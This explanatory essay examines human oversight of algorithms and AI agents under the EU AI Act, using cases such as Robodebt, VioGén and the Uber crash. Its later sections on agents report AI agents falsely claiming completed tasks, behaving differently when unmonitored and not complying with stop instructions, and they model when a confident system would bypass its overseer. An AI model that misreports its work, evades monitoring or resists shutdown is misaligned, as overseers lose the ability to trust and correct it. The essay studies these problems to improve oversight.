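Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that benefit recipients had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency. Differences often led to a debt notice. The comparison was unreliable because it spread annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and honestly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those without work.

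Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded quantity over accuracy. It concludes that staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system, but that their intentions did not fit the role.

That diagnosis puts too much weight on the staff. A volume target changes what people aim for, but it also takes away the time they need to look at payslips, so the reviewers probably lacked information as well. Conscientious replacements with the same target would have caught some more errors but missed the target, so the remedy had to start with the managers who set it.

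In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel had the causal power to brake but, EDPS reports, was watching a television show on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this distraction impaired the driver's ability to act in time, and that Uber's system did not do enough to keep the driver watching the road.

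This was a foreseeable failure of self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense. Their example is a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. An employer who creates such a job should plan for lapses, for instance with shorter shifts and a system that detects when the driver looks away.

### What does 95% agreement prove?

VioGén is a Spanish system that helps police assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. A high agreement rate like this could mean that officers defer to the system or that its recommendations are accurate.

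In the invented example below, three police stations each handle 1,000 assessments, of which the system gets 50 wrong. Officers at each station change 50 assessments, so all three stations have an agreement rate of 95%. A change corrects a wrong assessment but makes a right one wrong.

| Station | Which assessments officers change | Errors left or added |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 50 wrong ones | 0 |
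| B | 25 wrong and 25 right | 50 |
| C | 50 at random | about 95 |

Oversight is excellent at station A, brings no benefit at station B, and almost doubles the number of errors at station C. To tell the stations apart, an auditor has to know which assessments officers changed, in which direction, and whether they were right to change them.

The last point is difficult in domestic violence cases because police protection affects what happens next. If officers raise a woman's risk level and protect her, and no attack follows, the change may have been unnecessary or it may have saved her life. Independent specialists could instead reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the score or the officer's decision. They could still be wrong, but their judgement would not depend on whether the protection worked.

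Evidence about working conditions also helps to interpret the 95% figure. In Poland, low override rates coincided with shortages of time, fear of supervisors and outright prohibitions, so deference is the most likely explanation for much of the agreement. The EDPS gives no comparable evidence about the Spanish officers, so the 95% figure justifies an investigation but doesn't establish that they were deferring.

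### Who takes the blame?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world and argues that they have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, the promise of oversight still reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected. When one of these algorithms causes harm, the agency and the vendor can shift responsibility to the junior employee who approved the result.

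Wilson and colleagues describe a similar problem in marketing and public debate, where people mention a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, without evidence that the human has any effect. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than banning governments from using algorithms or leaving algorithms to decide alone. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It must also present evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public then reviews these documents, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval.

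This criticism applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR than to the AI Act. Human involvement can make Article 22 inapplicable, but the aid system stays high-risk under the Act regardless of who signs the decisions. However, the Act has no equivalent of Green's approval stage, since neither the provider nor the department needs public approval before the aid system goes into use.

The researcher Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame and so protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The EDPS cites Elish on the Air France crash of 2009, in which 228 people died. Ice had blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots had to fly manually with little warning. They failed to recognise that the aircraft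 had stalled. Elish argues that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last moment, so a design that relies on them to do so is itself at fault.

After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some responsibility for choosing to look away from the road, but the conviction does nothing to keep other safety drivers attentive.

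According to Sterz and colleagues, someone is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. An organisation that denies its overseers any of these cannot fairly blame them for the result. Responsibility can also be shared, so a Robodebt employee who had time to check a notice and chose not to would be responsible along with the managers. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this as a definition of legal liability, which varies between areas of law.

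Overseers seem to sense when their choice is not real. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one. This finding doesn't show whether they performed worse.

### Oversight as one safeguard among several

Defenders of human oversight reply that it doesn't have to catch every error. The EDPS describes it as one of several complementary measures, and Gaube and colleagues place it within a larger system of risk management. For example, if an aid system makes 200 wrong decisions, caseworkers might correct 80 and appeals another 30, leaving 90. But the safeguards complement each other only if they fail in different cases. A family that doesn't know how to document its income may also be the least likely to appeal, so both safeguards could miss the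 error.

Sterz and colleagues also point to studies in which operators did identify a system's errors, and to designs that give people a more manageable task. One such design uses conformal prediction, a statistical method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, it takes effect automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people and system together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set.

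An aid system could use this method to decide clear applications and ask a caseworker to choose between two amounts, such as €180 and €520, for an unclear one. But the method's guarantee holds only on average across all cases, so it can fail for a small group such as self-employed applicants. Under Article 14, an overseer should also be able to override any output, so the caseworker would need a way to enter another amount, such as €350, even if that lost some of the gain in accuracy.

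Supporters of the defence accept that it has limits. The EDPS says that systems that violate fundamental rights should be prohibited, not left for a reviewer to correct. Like Green, it wants institutional review before deployment, such as public evaluation and approval. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often oversight can work well enough to rely on, which depends on the remedies available.

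### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

EDPS cites experimental research on process control in which showing overseers examples of system failures during training reduced automation bias. This does not show that a single training day will keep caseworkers alert for years.

Threat image projection tests airport security screeners during live work. It inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they caught or missed one. The EDPS recommends the technique to maintain attention but gives no figures on its effect. AESIA's forced-error mode, by contrast, is only for test environments. A department could get closer to the airport method by planting complete fictitious applications in the queue and blocking any payment on them. It should not falsify the recommendation on a real family's file, because a caseworker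 who missed the mistake would harm that family.

The evidence on recording a judgement before seeing an AI system's output is mixed. Sterz and colleagues report that making people take time to think about a case before deciding seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer, but also makes people less willing to accept the system. In the Milan mammography experiment, forming a view first barely helped.

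There is a strong case for giving reviewers more time per case, because they can't check documents such as bank statements without time to open them. The EDPS cites 2017 aviation research indicating that time pressure can worsen automation bias. The research does not show how many errors an extra two minutes per file would prevent, so a department would have to measure that in its own trial.

A second reviewer can catch a colleague's mistakes, but much depends on how the review is arranged. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which one person checks another's decision, from parallel review, in which two people decide without seeing each other's answers. Parallel review, as with biometric matches, keeps the two judgements independent but requires both people to do the full work. Each reviewer may also rely on the other. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example with two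 designated overseers and found that responsibility could become so diffuse that neither acted.

Sampling usually comes too late to prevent the errors it finds, but it can reveal patterns if the department chooses the sample well. If self-employed people make up 10% of applicants, a random sample of 100 files will contain only about ten of theirs, too few to distinguish bias from chance. A sample of 50 self-employed and 50 other applicants requires the same number of reviews and gives a much better comparison, though the department must reweight the results before calculating an overall error rate.

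Outside audits have found problems. One produced the 95% figure for VioGén, and another identified the risk of discrimination in Poland. Neither case shows that an audit by itself improves decisions. The Polish government abandoned its scheme only after campaigners, the human rights commissioner and a court also became involved.

The evidence for protecting people who override AI systems comes mainly from cases such as Poland's. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can help or hurt oversight. An overseer who must explain decisions may pay more attention, but one who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. A sensible policy would treat wrong overrides and wrong acceptances alike, and would not discipline employees for either if they had examined the evidence. No trial in these sources tests whether such a policy changes behaviour.

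The most ambitious remedy is the legal scholar Johann Laux's "institutionalised distrust", which comes from democratic theory. Democracies don't assume that officials are competent and honest, but limit their power and let others challenge them. Laux would treat AI overseers the same way. As EDPS summarises the six principles, organisations should:

- justify why they use a system and what they expect from it;
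- limit or rotate overseers' terms, so that they don't grow too close to the provider or their own institution;
- involve several people or bodies in oversight decisions;
- give each oversight body a narrow mandate;
- make oversight open to challenge in court;
- disclose how oversight works, including the results of tests.

Nobody appears to have tested the package as a whole. Rotation could do harm if experienced overseers leave just as they have learned a system's weak points. The EDPS warns that the approach may fail where an organisation's norms are biased, since a second reviewer from the same office may share the bias. Laux presents the package as a general framework that would not guarantee safe systems.

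### What the Dagstuhl framework adds

Gaube and colleagues developed their 2026 framework from a week-long research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in summer 2025. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people, and consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

The framework separates the task from its oversight and divides oversight into at least three layers: real-time, systemic and compliance. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. Overseers in each layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and people can pass a problem to another layer. For instance, a Polish caseworker who suspected a problem with the scoring formula would have needed a systemic overseer with access to the formula and the power to change it.

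Separating monitoring from intervention makes it easier to see which condition is missing. Monitoring depends on epistemic access, and intervention depends on causal power. Gaube and colleagues further divide intervention into the overseer's capability (including authority, skill and willingness) and the feasibility of the action. A caseworker may have the authority to override a decision, but if an override takes 40 minutes of paperwork, it is hardly feasible with 25 files a day.

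The researchers filled in the framework's documentation template for hiring, air traffic control, medical diagnosis and automated insulin delivery. In the insulin example, the real-time overseer is usually the patient, or sometimes a parent or school nurse. This person compares the readings with physical symptoms such as shaking or sweating and can switch to manual dosing. Clinicians and the manufacturer's engineers form the systemic layer and study past data for problems such as repeated high blood sugar after meals.

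The AI Act's division of duties leaves a gap when a patient oversees the pump at home. The patient is not a deployer, so nobody has a deployer's duty to ensure that the patient is rested, trained and able to hear an alarm. The manufacturer therefore has to build more of the protection into the pump and its instructions.

Filling in the template exposed risks that the teams might otherwise have missed. But the teams included people who wrote the framework, and they tested whether people could use the template, not whether using it prevents harm. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with oversight rules remains hard to test because the criteria are hard to turn into measurements.

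### Records that separate real from nominal oversight

In the air traffic example, systems log every action controllers take, and developers study which recommendations the controllers accepted or rejected. A regulator could ask an aid department for similar records. The list below combines that idea with lessons from the Polish and Australian cases.

| Record | Warning sign | Reassuring sign |
|---|---|---|
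| Time spent and documents opened | Staff approve refusals in seconds without opening the evidence | Staff spend longer on doubtful files |
| Answers edited after the first score | Staff keep changing answers until the score fits | Edits follow new evidence |
| What happened to each override | Managers cancel overrides, or the payment software ignores them | The human decision reaches the applicant |
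| Targets and instructions to staff | Managers reward volume or discourage overrides | Caseloads match the oversight plan |
| Fictitious files planted in the queue | Staff miss most of the planted errors | Staff catch most of them and change few correct results |
| Fault reports to the developers | Nobody sends any, or nobody answers | Developers fix the fault or explain why not |

No single record is conclusive. Staff who know that the software measures their time can leave a file open without reading it. Results from planted files and decisions that caseworkers make without seeing the recommendation are harder to fake, so a regulator should give these the most weight and choose the files itself where it can.

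Close monitoring can also undermine caseworkers' freedom to override the system, which it is meant to document. If supervisors use the records to rank caseworkers by override rate, they will learn which rate keeps them out of trouble. A department could avoid this by giving supervisors only pooled figures and reserving individual records for auditors and investigations of serious harm.

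## Can AI agents be overseen under the same rules?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email, databases and payment software, with little prompting from people. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service, recruitment and clinical decision support among the current uses of agents.

The AI Act does not define "AI agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category, but the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. Article 14 therefore applies to high-risk agents without amendment, although lawmakers wrote it before agents were widely used. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

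### One task, thousands of steps

Suppose the department replaces its aid system with an agent and tells it to review the existing awards of 200 families a day. For each family, the agent fetches tax and bank records, emails the applicant about missing documents, recalculates the award, changes the payment and informs the housing office. At 40 steps per family, the agent takes 8,000 steps a day. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take about 67 hours, and eight caseworkers have only 56 hours a day between them.

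Article 14(4) provides for overseers to interpret and override the system's "output". The old system's output was clearly the recommendation on the caseworker's screen, but the agent produces a long chain of actions. A wrongful cut may start with the wrong person's tax record at step 3, even though the calculation looks correct by step 35.

The agent may also finish before anyone looks. If it completes a file in two minutes, a caseworker who opens the file after five minutes will find the payment changed and the letter sent. The department can restore the payment, but the housing office will still know what it read. If separate agents read documents, calculate awards and write to families, stopping only the agent that writes the letters would let the others keep cutting awards without anyone telling the families.

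The insulin pump also acts without human approval, but it only delivers insulin, so a dose limit removes much of the danger. An agent with access to email and payments can cause harm in too many ways for one limit to cover.

### When is an agent high-risk?

An agent is high-risk under the same tests as any other system, and the aid agent meets them because it evaluates eligibility for public benefits. Its provider would not avoid this classification by splitting the agent into parts. In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and it applies the same rule to agents that coordinate linked actions. A tool that summarises documents might be exempt on its own, but not as a component of the aid agent. A system that only suggests which office should assess an application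 is not high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility.

Companies also sell agents for all kinds of office work. Under the European Commission's draft, such an agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the provider says nothing about those uses, the agent is therefore likely to count as high-risk.

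If the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses and the department adapts the agent to assess aid anyway, the department becomes the provider and takes on the design duties in Article 14. The July 2026 amendments require the original provider to help, for example by supplying technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be adapted for high-risk use, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The department would then have to prove that people can oversee an agent whose workings it may be unable to examine, which is a strong reason not to use such an agent for aid decisions.

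### Does Article 14 assume too much control?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the powers in Article 14(4) "presuppose a control framework that is difficult to establish" for agents. In their view, the article assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time, and that halting the system or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Agents may work too fast for people to follow and may pass tasks to other agents. A kill switch that responds to particular events works only if someone foresaw those events. Some actions cannot be rolled back because they leave no earlier safe state to return to.

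The paper begins with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them. By the end of the month the machine had lost money. A manager who looked at one discounted sale might have seen nothing wrong, because the problem was visible only across many sales.

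The code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a systemic risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues find little in it about ways to control agents, such as model-level emergency stops.

The argument is convincing on reversal and on following the agent's work, but weaker on stopping. A person can press a stop button for a reason nobody predicted, while an automatic kill switch needs a trigger that someone defined beforehand. The department could also block the agent's access to the payment software whatever the agent was doing, but it would be harder to notice in time that it should.

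Article 14 is also more flexible than the criticism suggests. Overseers must have the listed powers "as appropriate and proportionate", so the law does not plainly require a person to follow all 8,000 steps. But a more autonomous agent generally needs stronger safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues add that oversight can be costly and can undermine the purpose of using an agent. That is a commercial problem for the provider, and Article 14 contains no exception for systems that oversight makes less profitable.

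### Setting the limits in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose moving much of the human work to before and after the agent acts. If people intervene in every action, the agent loses its purpose, and if they only review patterns, they may discover the harm too late. Before the agent starts, a person should therefore write down the conditions under which it may act. Baum and colleagues call this document a "normative agenda" and describe four kinds of content, which might look like this for the aid agent:

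| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Correct wrong awards; put accuracy before speed |
| Permissions and limits | May read tax records and raise awards; may not contact employers or cut more than ten awards a day |
| Considerations to weigh | Gaps in a self-employed person's records are not evidence of hidden income |
| Escalation triggers | Pause and call a caseworker if records conflict, the family faces eviction, or cuts in one group rise sharply |

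Writing this down is not enough to control the agent. Developers can train the agent to follow the agenda, build restrictions into its software, or put barriers around it. A barrier is the most dependable way to enforce the limit on cuts, because the payment software can reject the eleventh cut of the day even if the agent has misread its instructions.

While the agent runs, people respond to the escalation triggers. Afterwards they inspect what it did and revise the agenda. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles correspondence and declines meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken, but over a week most refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader may not have thought to write down that students deserve priority until seeing this pattern.

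This cycle places three demands on the technology. The agenda must be able to express reasons and exceptions as well as flat rules. The records must let a person compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, so a million justifications that nobody can read would not be enough. Revisions must reach the agent promptly. If a caseworker changes a rule on Monday and the agent applies the old one until Thursday, the next inspection will examine the wrong version.

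### Is this "effective" oversight?

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people can effectively oversee a system "during the period in which they are in use". Limits set beforehand seem to fall outside that period. Baum and colleagues reply that an agent's runtime has its own phases of specification, action and inspection. Their argument is persuasive if the department revises the limits every week, but much less so if the provider sets them once and nobody can change them, which Baum and Laux would classify as ordinary design.

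Point (d) of Article 14(4) is a bigger obstacle because it requires that overseers be able to override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". Baum and Laux acknowledge that limits set in advance shape the process but cannot change an individual decision. For example, a caseworker who tightens an agent's rules after it wrongly cuts a benefit has not reversed that cut. Anticipatory oversight alone therefore doesn't satisfy Article 14. It must be supplemented with escalation triggers that bring in a person before serious actions take effect, and a stop function that works at any time. Baum and colleagues agree that anticipatory oversight should be combined with intervention at runtime.

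Baum and colleagues match their three demands to points (a), (c), (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), but not to point (b), on automation bias. This omission is significant because people can rely too much on an agent's account of its own work. They cite a 2026 study in which researchers tried to make deployed agents fail. Some agents reported that they had completed a task when the system they were working on showed that they hadn't. An inspector in the aid department should therefore compare the agent's log with the payment records and, for some files, with what the family actually received.

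With these additions, the arrangement could meet the standard of effectiveness. The department would need evidence that the barriers work, that the triggers fire in the right cases and that caseworkers respond in time. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet their requirements, and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk deployments until agents do. They leave open whether deploying them sooner would also breach Article 14, which depends on each system's risks and context.

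The EU's scientific and ethics advisers take a similar but less absolute position. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026, calls for stronger testing and human oversight where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The department could also remove any of the agent's powers that people cannot control. An agent that gathers documents and proposes an award, but can't change a payment or write to the housing office, would still save a lot of time, and the caseworker would again have an output to override.

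### Who is responsible for the agenda?

Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer writes the agenda, a task that could fall under its Article 26 duties. The provider must make such control possible and could supply default limits and escalation triggers. It is disputed how far deployers must carry out measures a provider specifies, so the provider would be wise to make a completed agenda a condition of use.

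Writing an agenda might also turn the department into a provider. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, but Baum and colleagues consider the threshold unclear. The risk seems small if the provider planned for the settings and covered their permitted range in its conformity assessment. It is much greater if the department gives the agent new tools or removes the provider's limits.

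Moral responsibility is a separate matter. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets the agenda must answer for harm within the scope of their role even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. Answering means explaining and justifying, and the person is to blame only if they have neither a justification nor an excuse. If the agenda was sound but the software failed to apply it, the provider must answer too, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

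This account fits the research-group leader better than the aid department. Baum and colleagues limit it to one person supervising one or more agents, and say it needs further work where several people share oversight, agents negotiate with each other, or an institution is in charge. Most deployers of high-risk agents will probably be organisations. The account also doesn't settle who pays compensation. A department should at least name the person who approves each version of the agenda, and give that person the time and authority to change it.

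### Which actions should need approval?

The same person can have different roles for different actions. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses a route that the driver can override, and brakes in an emergency within settings that someone chose earlier. The department can likewise require approval for only some of the agent's steps.

The figures below are invented. The agent takes 8,000 steps a day, of which 40 are harmful. The department has listed 300 of the daily steps as risky, such as cutting a payment, and these include 32 of the harmful ones. An automated monitor flags 24 of the harmful steps and 76 harmless ones. Caseworkers recognise 20% of harmful steps when they have 30 seconds for each, 60% when they have three minutes, and 80% when they have six minutes and the monitor has flagged the step.

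| Scheme | Steps people check | Staff time per day | Harmful steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 8,000 | 67 hours | 8 |
| Approve risky steps only | 300 | 15 hours | 19 |
| Check what the monitor flags | 100 | 10 hours | 19 |
| Approve risky steps and monitor the rest | about 380 | 23 hours | 23 |

Having caseworkers approve every step does worst because they are assumed to catch few harmful steps in 30 seconds. They would have to recognise 48% of harmful steps at that speed to match the next two schemes. The table also leaves out harmless steps that caseworkers wrongly block.

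There is good reason to expect a low catch rate, though. When people approve every step, only one request in 200 is harmful, so a caseworker learns that clicking "approve" is nearly always right. Among the risky steps, about one in nine is harmful. The research on how attention fades during monitoring does not cover approval requests from agents, but frequent, nearly identical requests seem likely to make attention fade too.

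Each of the less demanding schemes can miss problems. A list of risky steps misses harm that builds up from ordinary steps, as with the refused student meetings. An automated monitor may miss what the agent misses, especially if both use similar models. Anthropic repeated the vending machine experiment with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO". According to Gardhouse and colleagues, results improved in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

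For the aid agent, the combined scheme is probably the best of the four. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so the monitor may direct caseworkers' attention but can't replace them. If nobody answers an escalation, the agent should put the step on hold. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents may follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they don't. Caseworkers should therefore inspect some steps at random, without any sign the agent could detect.

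### The off-switch game

These schemes work best if the agent does not resist when a person stops it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) uses a simple mathematical model to study when a system would have an incentive to let a person stop it. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action's value to that person is U, which the system doesn't know for certain.

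Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value of U, and switching off is worth 0. If the system defers, a rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never lower than U and never lower than 0, it follows that:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

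- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person blocks the harmful action.

The system benefits from deferring because it is uncertain about U. If it were certain that U was +10, it would get 10 whether it deferred or acted, so it would have no reason to prefer being overseen.

Human error weakens the result. If the person makes the right choice with probability p in either case, deferring is worth 14p − 8. At p = 80%, this is 3.2, still better than the alternatives. If p is below about 57%, deferring has negative value, and the system would do better to switch itself off.

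A more confident system has less reason to defer to people. If U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, acting at once has an expected value of 7. Deferring to someone who is right 80% of the time has an expected value of 6.8, so the system would do slightly better by ignoring that person. This is a problem for human oversight because the incentive to defer shrinks as systems become more reliable than the people who check them. An overconfident system will also bypass people in cases where they could have helped.

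The model also assumes that waiting has no downside, that the person can respond in time, and that the system's aim is to benefit that person. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If developers trained the aid agent to close as many files as possible, a caseworker's decision to stop it would only reduce its score. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some models did not comply with instructions to stop. The department should therefore be able to cut off the agent's access to email and payments through external controls that the agent cannot change.
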